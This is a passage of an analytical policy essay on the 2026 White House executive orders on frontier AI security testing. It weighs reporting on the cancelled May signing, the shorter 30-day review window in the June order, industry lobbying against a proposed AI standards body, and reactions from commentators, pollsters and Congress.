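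The launch also bears on Sacks's point about small updates. GPT-5.6 came in three versions: Sol, the most powerful, and the cheaper Terra and Luna. OpenAI described Terra as about as good as GPT-5.5 at half the price, which sounds more like a cost-saving update than a dangerous new invention. Yet all three versions were part of the limited release, so customers who wanted only a cheaper model also had to wait. The government may have seen a risk in each version, since OpenAI reported strong gains in hacking ability across the family, or OpenAI may have preferred to launch them together.

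Still, the broad release was cleared only twelve days after the limited launch, sooner than even the 14-day window industry officials had asked for. Including the month of previews, the total was about six weeks, roughly half of the May order's maximum.

*From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), by the political risk firm RANE, argued that the June restrictions threatened to slow American innovation and help Chinese companies build and sell competing models abroad. It was published on 29 June, before the government lifted either set of limits. Limits lasting twelve or nineteen days are unlikely to decide a technology race. The argument about foreign sales is stronger, because customers outside the United States had now seen Washington cut off an American model overnight.

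### Whether June proved Sacks right

Some people who had made the same prediction as Sacks thought it had proved correct. In early June the online post *Trump signs executive order for AI testing* included the view that the order was "teeing up the infrastructure for a model licensing regime". On 26 June FAI's *What Should Be Done* (2026), a post from the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology think tank, said events had confirmed this analysis. It added that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get approval.

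Sacks warned that, because of the order, companies would need the government's permission to release their models. Companies did need permission within weeks, but the evidence that the order caused this is much weaker.

The government was controlling releases before either order existed. It had reportedly stopped Anthropic from offering Mythos to more companies that spring, while the May order was still a draft. In June it withdrew Anthropic's models under a 2018 law, on the authority of a Commerce Secretary who had played little part in writing the order. The order's framework did not exist yet, and agencies had 60 days, until 1 August, to design it. Even if Trump had signed the May order on schedule, their deadline would have been 20 July, by which time Fable 5 was back online and GPT-5.6 had clearance.

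The OpenAI case better supports Sacks's objection. Two of the offices involved in the May order asked for the limits, and the release to trusted partners followed the order's design. OpenAI said it was accepting the limits while it worked with the administration to develop "the cyber Executive Order framework". The company might have agreed to the limits without an order, especially having seen what happened to Anthropic two weeks earlier. But the order gave officials a ready-made procedure to ask for, and made the request look like part of an established policy.

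The Center for American Progress combines the two cases. It argues that no single step created a licensing system, but that the export controls on Anthropic implicitly threatened every other developer and so made the voluntary scheme hard to refuse. This is the most convincing account of how Sacks could have been right. But on this account the decisive pressure came from a power the government had with or without the order, so cancelling the signing could not have removed the threat.

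Frazier and Rozenshtein had made a competing prediction on 26 May. They argued that without the order, the government would still interfere with AI companies, but through back channels and on terms that changed from case to case. In a crisis, the White House would have to improvise and would probably overreach. The events of June fit this prediction rather well. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* concluded that the country had no clear, public process for restricting a model. By late June, some people in the industry were longing for Biden-style regulation, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026).

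But their prediction was not properly tested either, because Trump had signed the revised order by then and it did not prevent the improvising. A finished framework might have helped, or it might have made no difference, since neither version of the order set out what officials should do about a model they considered dangerous, which was the problem they faced on 12 June.

The agencies reportedly completed the framework in early August, but the administration declined to publish it. Conner (2026) called the result a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*, published by the legal site Lawfare on 13 October. Adam Conner also wrote the August article for the Center for American Progress, so both articles reflect one person's judgement, although the Foundation for American Innovation had reached a similar judgement from a different political direction. Because the framework was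 still secret, outsiders could not tell which models it covered, whether a company could refuse to take part without consequences, or whether a participating developer could share its model with foreign governments. An industry source had raised the last question with Axios in May.

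## What happened next: the June order and the September appeals

WIRED credits Wiles, Bessent and Cairncross with reviving the order by getting Trump to reconsider in the last days of May. Without the revived order, the agencies would have had no framework to finish in August. Two officials told the magazine that senior aides had persuaded Trump that the administration could not put off a framework for AI indefinitely.

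Some AI companies helped revive the order. Executives at several of the largest firms told the administration that it could not delay an order forever, because their models would only become more powerful. AI companies had also complained in May that a 90-day window was too long. A company that wanted an order with a shorter window could easily have done both, so some of the lobbying that helped stop the May order may have come from firms that later helped revive it.

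Treasury Secretary Bessent also wanted an order because he hoped to explore a similar cross-border arrangement with China. Those talks were on hold until the administration had settled its own policy, one person told WIRED. Trump had refused to sign because he feared for the US lead over China.

Officials worked on the text over the weekend. On Monday 1 June Wiles and Bessent attended a meeting at the White House. Sacks joined by phone, so they could hear his objections and answer them. On 21 May, if Politico's official was right, nobody else at the White House had known he was calling. WIRED does not name Trump among those present at the June meeting, but he gave his approval that night because he felt that enough of the industry accepted a 30-day window.

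Aides wrote the final language on Tuesday morning, and the order was public by 12.48 p.m., when the legal site Lawfare posted *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026). Trump signed the order without a ceremony. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each called it an important step, according to *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (O'Brien, 2026).

WIRED's account of these days probably came mostly from Wiles's side, since it describes the order as a victory for her. But Sacks confirmed in a post on X that he took part in discussions about the order and liked the shorter window. The signed text is also consistent with a hurried compromise, because the aides changed very little.

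### The two texts compared

The table compares the official text of the June order, which the White House sent to the Federal Register, with the draft that Gizmodo published in May. It omits changes in punctuation and capitalization.

| Part | Leaked draft | June order |
|---|---|---|
| Section 1, purpose | Praises American AI companies, promises no "overly burdensome regulation" | The same |
| Section 2, government defences | Security directives, the clearinghouse under the Treasury, a search for grant money, more hiring | The same duties, agencies and deadlines |
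| Section 3, opening | Agencies consult the director of NIST | Agencies consult the Secretary of Commerce, "through" the director of NIST |
| Section 3(a), secret tests | The director of the National Security Agency decides which models the scheme covers | The same |
| Section 3(b), voluntary framework | Government access for up to **90 days** before release to other trusted partners | Government access for up to **30 days** before release to other trusted partners |
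| Section 3(b), choice of partners | Developers and the government choose them together | The same, with a numbering mistake corrected |
| Section 3(c), licensing | No reading of the section may authorise a mandatory licence | The same, word for word |
| Section 4, prosecutions | The Attorney General gives priority to crimes that use AI to break into computers | The same |
| Section 5, general provisions | Nobody gains a right to sue under the order | The same |

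In *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), the lobbying firm BGR identified the same two notable differences, the window and the Commerce Secretary. The Commerce change may only make the wording consistent, though it looks like a win for Lutnick, who had played little part in the drafting. The same sentence already involved the National Security Agency through the Secretary of War and the cybersecurity agency through the Secretary of Homeland Security, and the new wording does the same for NIST, which is part of Lutnick's department. It still gives him only a right to be consulted.

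The shorter window was a real concession. With a 30-day window, the hypothetical developer that finished a major model on 1 March would release it to the public on 28 April instead of 27 June. Sacks had worried about small updates, and the aides added no exemption for them, but the shorter window reduced that problem too. If officials insisted on reviewing the developer's August update, they would not need it until 2 July, two months after the original model came out, whereas under the draft the two reviews could have overlapped. Like the draft, the June order sets no limit on how long the trusted partners can have a model before the public does.

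### The clause against licensing

*The New York Times* reported that the June order added a clause against mandatory licensing. *The Washington Times* (2026) gave a similar impression by describing the draft as government prescreening "framed as voluntary" and then presenting the clause as one way the signed version "threads the needle".

The leaked draft already contained the clause. Gizmodo quoted it in the week of the cancelled signing and commented that it made Trump's change of mind a little puzzling. Politico published the draft on 22 May, eleven days before Trump signed the June order. PPC Land's *Trump's AI cybersecurity order* (2026) reports that officials and some industry representatives had been passing the draft around since late on the Tuesday before the ceremony. Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026) states that both the draft and the June order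 rule out a licence.

As early as 8 May, people familiar with the plans said that the order would not require government approval for new models, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Prepares AI Security Order That Omits Mandatory Model Tests* (2026).

The leaked copy is dated "May XX", so it may not be the exact version that was waiting for Trump on Thursday. But for the *Times* to be right, someone would have had to delete the clause on Wednesday or Thursday, while Sacks was warning about compulsory reviews, and someone else would have had to restore it later word for word. The *Times* much more likely made a mistake.

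The clause was not new, so Trump's refusal gained Sacks no further protection against licensing, which he reportedly feared most. He praised the result anyway. Either the window had bothered him more than licensing, or he accepted what he could get.

### What a delay of twelve days can show

Industry officials had wanted to cut the window from 90 days to 14. The June order cut it to 30 but gave them nothing else of substance. The law firm Arnold & Porter concluded in *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) that the "core architecture" of the draft had survived, including the classified review of frontier models.

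Sean Cooksey, a managing director at BGR and Vance's former counsel, thought that Sacks had perhaps won the battle over the delay but "lost the war". He pointed out that the government would still set the standards for which models counted, and that the old fear of a voluntary scheme becoming mandatory remained. That verdict is fair if Sacks wanted to kill the order, but he did rather well if he mainly wanted a shorter window, as he told the drafters in May.

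The order's quick revival shows that the May intervention had limited power. Sacks, and perhaps the others, could stop a ceremony within hours and get a number changed, but they could not hold the order back for two weeks once Wiles and Bessent pushed back. Headlines that three billionaires had killed the order were out of date by 2 June.

The short delay does not mean the intervention was weak. It was short partly because Trump's staff worked hard for the order, and his approval was uncertain enough that some AI executives had told WIRED they did not know whether he would sign anything. If his staff had done less, the same phone calls might have blocked the order permanently.

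The length of the delay also does not show who caused it. Trump would have asked for a shorter window if Sacks alone had persuaded him, if Musk and Zuckerberg had joined in, or if he had disliked the 90 days all along. We also cannot tell from the 2 June signing whether Trump had shelved the order or only postponed it, because he could have signed it in either case.

### A regulator paid for by the industry

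The next big argument over AI rules began on 14 July, when Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a "Frontier AI Standards Body" to test models before release. The industry would fund it and the federal government would oversee it. According to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026), its reviews would be voluntary at first but could become mandatory for the most powerful systems.

Hassabis's model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a non-government body that supervises American brokerage firms. The brokers pay for it, and the Securities and Exchange Commission oversees it. The comparison is imperfect because FINRA does not approve individual financial products before firms sell them, as Tech Times UK's *Zuckerberg Privately Warned Trump on AI Regulation* (2026) points out. Hassabis's proposal was milder than that of Anthropic's Amodei, who wanted a federal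 agency with the power to block a release from its first day, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

In mid-August, White House officials presented a version of the idea to Trump and to companies including Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. Tech Times UK, citing Politico, reported that Trump then called Zuckerberg in the week of 17 August and that Zuckerberg objected during the call.

Politico's two sources disagreed about how strongly Zuckerberg had opposed the plan. A senior White House official said Zuckerberg had made his opposition clear. Another person familiar with the conversation said he had not asked Trump to drop the plan, and had focused on making sure that anyone appointed to the body would share the administration's relaxed approach to regulation.

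On 17 September *The Wall Street Journal* reported appeals to Trump by Zuckerberg, Musk and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia. The article, reprinted by Hindustan Times as *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI* (2026), describes senior officials meeting almost daily for months to plan possible safeguards. The three men had spoken with Trump separately in recent weeks and urged him to keep his light-touch approach, according to Abdullahi (2026), in *Zuckerberg, Musk and Huang Reportedly Urged Trump to Reject AI Regulator*. Trump did not go ahead with the proposal.

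People familiar with the discussions told the Journal that the three worried about concentrating influence in OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A Korean summary, 헤럴드경제 미주판's *젠슨황·저커버그·머스크, 트럼프 설득…AI규제기구 무산* (2026), adds that they raised concerns about who would run the body. That concern matches what Politico's second source said about Zuckerberg two weeks earlier, so it is one of the better-supported details.

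### Would it have entrenched the leaders?

The worry about entrenchment is reasonable. Few people can test a frontier model properly, and many of them work or have worked for the leading developers. If they wrote the tests, the tests would probably favor their own companies' methods. A competitor could then have to wait for a result from a body that its rivals had largely staffed and paid for. The proposal also came from an executive at one of the three companies, which added to the worry.

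The argument is less convincing from Meta and SpaceX than it would be from a start-up. *Gang of 3* (Duprey, 2026) reports that Meta expected to spend between $130 billion and $145 billion on capital investment in 2026, and that SpaceX put $15.83 billion into AI computing in a single quarter. Companies of that size could afford the tests and would presumably help to fund the body. They had good reason to ask who would appoint its staff, but that was a weaker reason to have no body at all.

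Huang's position was different because Nvidia sells chips to much of the industry. Its customers include Musk, who had told investors in August that SpaceX would build exclusively on Nvidia chips. Slower releases might mean fewer sales, but Huang had said that Nvidia could supply only about 70% of demand, so a modest slowdown would have cost it little at first.

Musk's position is the hardest to classify. When Amodei published an essay that autumn arguing for slower AI development, Musk replied that "Dario" was right, according to 헤럴드경제 미주판. But Musk's own AI company, by then called SpaceXAI, had announced no plan to slow down. He could want slower development and also distrust a regulator that might favour Anthropic, so his opposition to one proposal is a poor guide to what he thought of another.

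### Calls, visits and denials

It is unclear whether the three men phoned Trump or met him in person. Abdullahi writes that they "separately spoke with" him, and 헤럴드경제 미주판 also mentions only separate conversations. Duprey describes them as "working the phones" and puts all three calls in the previous week. The Korean journalist 정 (2026), in *젠슨황·머스크, AI 빅3 주도 '민간 감독 기구' 설립 무산시켜*, writes that each of them met Trump. All these articles summarise the same Journal report, so at least one writer probably guessed.

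Only Zuckerberg's conversation has firmer details. Politico reported that Trump phoned him about a month before the Journal's story. Unless the two men spoke again in September, Duprey's "last week" is wrong about Zuckerberg's call.

None of these summaries mentions a denial from Zuckerberg, Musk or Huang. In May, Musk and Meta had both answered the Post within about a day. The summaries of the Journal's report appeared within about a day too, so they could have missed a late reply, and short summaries often leave denials out. But the three had little reason to deny a report that they had privately warned Trump against aggressive regulation. OODA Loop's *Tech CEOs, Trump Administration Ask G-20 to Adopt Pro-AI Policies* describes them, along with Altman, giving the same warning in public at a Group of 20 summit in early September.

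Their effect on Trump is as uncertain as it was in May. 헤럴드경제 미주판 credits them with stopping the regulator, but also reports that Sacks had kept pressing Trump to regulate as little as possible, while Wiles, Bessent and Cairncross pushed for more oversight. Trump may not have needed much persuading, since he had recently posted that a sick conspiracy against AI and data centres was under way and that only China welcomed it.

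### The accord of 29 September

Less than two weeks after the Journal's story, Zuckerberg helped to write an alternative, the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump signed it on 29 September, the same day he hosted a lunch for AI executives and renamed artificial intelligence "super intelligence" across the executive branch. The accord calls for four layers of safety controls from developers but sets no penalties or timetable, according to Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*.

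The idea came from a conversation between Zuckerberg and House Speaker Mike Johnson, who sat next to each other at a state dinner for President Xi the week before. Gold (2026) first reported this in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge*. Zuckerberg then talked to Huang about principles for the executives' next meeting with Trump and sent round a draft before the lunch. Huang helped win over the other guests.

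Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon were at the lunch where the executives agreed the accord, but neither company signed it. Without their signatures, it is hard to treat the accord as the position of the whole industry, which Zuckerberg told reporters outside the White House was his aim. He called the accord "a start" and said nobody intended it to be the only step.

This is much better evidence of Zuckerberg's influence than anything reported in May. Gold had one source, and two others confirmed the story. Politico then found five people familiar with the meeting, who described Zuckerberg as the chief architect. Two of the five said that Huang and administration officials had also shaped the text. Meta declined to comment to Politico.

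### How far this supports the May reports

By the autumn it was clear that Zuckerberg had access to Trump, opposed outside control over releases, and could influence what the White House did. That makes it more believable that he argued against the May order when he and Trump spoke. He had written in August that a policy holding back a model by "even a month" would add significant risk to American leadership over China, so he is unlikely to have been comfortable with a three-month delay.

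Politico's report that Trump phoned Zuckerberg in August also makes Mickle's account, in which Trump placed the May call, more plausible. But one later call is only modest evidence of who called whom in May, and the two men may have grown closer in between.

Regular contact with the president doesn't settle whether the two men spoke on the morning of 21 May, as Axios reported, or that afternoon, as the Post's source said. The more often they talk, the less surprising it is that they spoke on the day of the cancelled signing, and the less that coincidence proves about the order.

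The later evidence about Musk is weaker. The Journal's report describes one conversation involving him, which was about a different plan. His main objection to that plan would not have applied to the May order, which assigned the tests to government agencies instead of an industry body. The report is consistent with Semafor's claim that he lobbied against the May order, but almost as consistent with his having ignored the order entirely.

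The May story may have shaped the later ones. After the Post's report, any journalist covering an abandoned AI rule would ask whether Musk and Zuckerberg had called the president, and sources would know that those names made a better story. This is less likely with the accord, because many people confirmed Zuckerberg's part in it and he spoke about it publicly.

The disagreement over the August call is a reason to be cautious about accounts of the May calls. Two people who knew about the August conversation gave Politico different accounts of what Zuckerberg wanted, and the White House official gave the more hostile one. Much of the May reporting also came from officials describing calls that had upset their plans. Zuckerberg could have asked for a shorter window or friendlier reviewers on 21 May, and an official who heard about the call later could honestly have described him as opposing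 the order.

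## How critics, supporters and voters judged the reversal

Most commentators assumed that phone calls had stopped the May order and said whether they were glad. They often failed to separate whether the order was good policy from whether private conversations on the day of the ceremony were a sound way to decide. Someone could think 90 days far too long and still believe that Trump should have heard from the drafters before he cancelled.

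### The complaint about process

Frazier and Rozenshtein made the fullest case against the way Trump decided, in an article for Lawfare five days after the cancelled ceremony. They argued that the order was about as modest as a government response to frontier models could be, and that if even this could not get through, voluntary review was the most this White House would accept and not a starting point for something firmer. They were soon wrong about that, at least in practice, because within three weeks the Commerce Department had used export controls to force two of Anthropic's models offline.

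Their larger complaint was that the White House had no reliable way to test rival factions' claims about frontier AI and reach a decision that would last, so policy depended on "whomever the president happened to talk to last". They thought this could hurt the industry too, because big companies and operators of critical infrastructure might put off using new models if they couldn't judge the risks. They concluded that stability would have to come from Congress as long as Trump made policy this way.

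The article's complaint would be just as strong if Musk and Zuckerberg, whose calls are disputed, spoke to Trump only after he had decided. The line under the headline mentions "a few last-minute calls", but the text describes only the one from Sacks and never names Musk or Zuckerberg.

Frazier and Rozenshtein conceded that the order had drawbacks, including later releases, overstretched testers, favouritism and a drift towards compulsion. They judged the cyber threat serious enough to justify them, but accepted that "reasonable minds can differ". Frazier had a stake in the draft because he and Dean Ball had proposed a similar testing period earlier in May, as he and Rozenshtein acknowledge in the article.

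The two authors put too little of the blame for Thursday on the officials who drafted the order Trump rejected. The drafters had skipped the usual inter-agency review and were still arguing over the terms after the invitations had gone out. A White House with a dependable process would have settled the length of the review window before asking anyone to fly to Washington.

### The case for a late change of mind

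An executive order is the president's own act, and he does not have to sign one just because his staff have finished it. He may consult anyone he likes, and Sacks was co-chair of a council that exists to advise him. A president who hears about an order only from the people who wrote it will mostly hear favorable views of it.

The change to the review window supports this view. The drafters had kept it at 90 days despite complaints, and the White House cut it to 30 only after Trump refused to sign. *A Tap on the Brakes?*, an analysis from the German Marshall Fund, a Washington think tank, attributes the cut to pushback from AI companies. The change delayed the order by twelve days, but the order gave agencies 60 days to design the scheme anyway. If late advice can remove the worst feature of a rule with so short a delay, it is hard to call the advice illegitimate.

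The delay did hold up more than the disputed part, since the measures for the government's own defences also had to wait.

A right to consult someone does not make a private call a good way to decide. The White House meeting of 1 June counts in favour of Frazier and Rozenshtein, because Wiles and Bessent could answer Sacks there, and much the same complaint led to a compromise within a day. A defender of the reversal could fairly reply that the meeting would not have happened if Trump had signed on 21 May.

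### Those who agreed with Trump

Frazier and Rozenshtein mention people who applauded the "delay or demise" of the order, but do not name any. The most direct praise in print was a Washington Examiner opinion piece of 1 June, *America does not need a shadow approval system for AI* (2026), which argued that Trump "made the right call". It accepted that AI would create real risks. But it saw a habit in Washington of responding to each powerful technology with anxiety, then a task force, then a process, until innovators are expected to wait for government approval, and it therefore opposed a "federal checkpoint" for frontier AI.

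That argument is about policy, and it would be just as strong if Trump had read the draft on his own and disliked it. It was outdated by the next day, when he signed an order with the same checkpoint and a shorter wait.

The free-market analysts who made similar objections on the record were mostly judging the June order. The International Center for Law & Economics' *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* quotes the centre's Kristian Stout, who liked that the order did not treat every model as needing "a federal permission slip". But he warned that the classified tests could still become a gatekeeping system that favoured established companies and gave future administrations too much power over developers. In the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Trump EO on AI recognizes innovation imperative but leaves room for overreach*, Wayne Crews credited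 the administration with rejecting formal licensing, but saw hints of a growing government role in identifying frontier models and selecting partners.

Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute told O'Brien that the order was a step in the right direction. But he worried about the discretion it gave the director of the National Security Agency, which he called a "dangerous precedent". He thought the government could use that discretion against companies it was fighting with, such as Anthropic.

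Trump's aides had changed so little that all these criticisms apply equally to the May draft. The reversal addressed none of them, so the claim that late advice stopped a bad rule is true of very little beyond the 90-day window.

Others thought the order was too weak, or regretted losing it. Just Security called the lack of a mandatory review the June order's main flaw. A columnist at PJ Media, a conservative site, was glad that Trump and not Biden was making the decision, but thought the technology companies "couldn't take 'yes' for an answer" and had talked themselves out of "a sensible deal". He blamed the companies for lobbying but did not fault Trump for listening to them. OpenAI and Anthropic, however, had backed the order.

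### The letter from Bannon and his allies

Trump had also received the opposite advice. On 15 May, six days before the planned signing, the conservative group Humans First sent him a letter signed by Steve Bannon and more than 60 others. WCBM's *Trump allies push for government testing, approval of ‘potentially dangerous’ AI systems* reports that around three dozen of the signatories were church leaders. Amy Kremer, a longtime Trump supporter who chairs the group, also signed.

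The letter compared the most powerful AI systems to nuclear technology and aviation, according to Axios, which published it on 18 May. It warned that such systems could soon help people to design bioweapons, break into critical infrastructure or manipulate financial markets. It asked for mandatory testing and for government approval before release, and objected to "unelected elites" experimenting on the public. Bannon has called AI "the most dangerous technology in the history of mankind", as The Standard's *As Trump cheerleads for AI some in MAGA world fret* recalls. (MAGA, for "Make America Great Again", is the name of Trump's political movement.)

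The signatories wanted a compulsory system, but the May order had a clause forbidding one, so Trump would have disappointed Bannon whether he signed it or refused to. Axios noted that even officials who favoured testing had backed away from the idea of government approval. Some later coverage is therefore only partly right to treat the signatories as the losers of 21 May.

The letter is more useful for showing how differently its signatories and Sacks made their cases. The signatories put their names to a public argument days before the decision, when anyone could read and answer it, while Sacks made his case in private on the last morning. Trump was free to give either argument as much weight as he liked, but the drafters and the public could see only the letter.

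### What voters told pollsters

On 22 May the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned that AI could threaten human survival, published a poll of Republican voters. It found that 79% wanted the government to test AI models before release and 87% wanted it to have the power to block models that threaten national security. Kahn reported the figures without giving the sample size, interview dates or question wording, all of which can change a result by many points.

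The sponsor, the Future of Life Institute, has a strong position of its own. Its open letters include a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. Jason Van Beek, a member of the institute's staff, also signed the Humans First letter, according to The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models*. Michael Kleinman, the institute's head of US policy, told Kahn that Sacks's side had won for now but that public opinion was against it.

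Nothing in Kahn's account suggests that the pollsters asked about the calls, and they could hardly have done so, since the results came out the day after the calls. The poll is evidence of how popular testing was, but it is not evidence of whether Republicans minded how Trump decided. It also does not quite match the May order, because the draft did not include the measure that had 87% support, a power to block releases.

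Other polls make the general finding more believable. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *National Tracking Poll* (2026) is the best documented of those on Republicans, and The Hill's *Majority of Republicans support mandatory AI testing* (2026) reports another result from the same group. The Institute for Family Studies' *Americans Want the White House to Safety Test AI* and the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* cover voters of all parties.

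| Poll | People asked | Subject | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | 750 Republican voters, 8–10 May, margin of error 4 points | Federal tests for national security risks before release | 47% strongly in favour, 30% somewhat |
| The same group, in The Hill | Republican voters | Mandatory, voluntary or no testing | 71% mandatory, 17% voluntary, 12% none |
| Institute for Family Studies | American voters | Evaluating AI systems for national security | 88% in favour |
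| AI Policy Institute | 1,007 likely voters, margin of error 4.2 points | Federal oversight of advanced AI, in eight wordings | 59% to 78% in favour |

These sponsors favour oversight too, and a member of the Institute for Family Studies signed the Humans First letter. The wording probably raised support in at least one survey, in which Americans for Responsible Innovation told Republican respondents that Trump was considering the plan. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, support was lowest, at 59%, for national security testing of the most capable models, the wording closest to the May order's proposal. Even so, a clear majority supported testing in every version.

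Most of these voters wanted more than the order offered, since 71% preferred mandatory tests. Their answers are therefore weak evidence of support for either the draft or its cancellation.

In a poll published in October by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, without backing from any advocacy group, 67% of adults disapproved of Trump's handling of AI (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). About eight in ten thought it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said the same of competing with China, the reason Trump had given for not signing. Respondents had by then seen five more months of AI news, so the disapproval cannot be attributed to the events of May.

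### Reactions in Congress

Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, attacked both the policy and the way Trump had decided it. In an essay excerpted in *READ*, from his Senate office, he wrote that the voluntary process did not go "nearly far enough", but that even this modest step had been too much once "a few powerful tech executives pushed back". He argued that America could not lead if its policy came from "whichever billionaire gets the President on the phone last". Kelly acknowledged that he knew the order's contents only from reports, but he stated as fact that Trump backed down when billionaires got him on the phone.

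Senator Mark Warner of Virginia, the senior Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, addressed the policy and did not mention the calls. In his office's *Warner Statement on Trump's AI Executive Order* (2026), issued on the day of the June signing, he welcomed the tests and the leading role for the National Security Agency, which his committee had put into its last three annual intelligence bills. He called the order a belated rehash of ideas that Trump had thrown out in his first year. Like Londoño, he feared that officials might use the partnerships to pressure companies, and his particular concern was that they might push companies to change their products or terms of service for partisan ends.

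After the signing, Republican Senator Ted Cruz of Texas said that the administration was right to recognise the cybersecurity risks and that it was now Congress's turn to act. Unlike Cruz, who was praising the result, Frazier and Rozenshtein had looked to Congress because they distrusted how the president made decisions.

Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Banking Committee, came closest to demanding answers. In a letter of 8 June, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), she asked its Republican chairman, Tim Scott, to hold a hearing with Bessent and Lutnick. She complained that companies could ignore the review whenever it became inconvenient. The letter cites WIRED's account of how Trump came to sign, which also covers Sacks's part in the May cancellation, so her staff had presumably read about it. But she asked to question only the officials responsible for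 AI policy and did not request Sacks, Musk or Zuckerberg.

In August, Kelly and Warner joined three other Democratic senators in writing to the administration, according to the Washington Examiner's *Senate Democrats ask Trump administration for answers on advanced AI models* (2026). By then they were concerned about the government's policy on limiting access to advanced models. The following month, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other advocates asked Trump to publish the framework agencies had drawn up under the June order. A framework is a more orderly way to handle a new model than a phone call, but outsiders have almost as little chance to dispute it while it stays secret.

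No committee is publicly known to have opened an inquiry into the calls or asked the White House for records of them. Republicans controlled both chambers in 2026, and minority members can write letters but cannot issue committee subpoenas on their own. Democrats had investigated Sacks before. Nextgov's *Democrats launch ethics investigation into AI and crypto czar David Sacks* (2025) reports that Warren and Representative Melanie Stansbury led a September 2025 letter asking whether he had exceeded the 130-day limit on his White House work. He had left that job by May 2026 but could still reach the president by phone.
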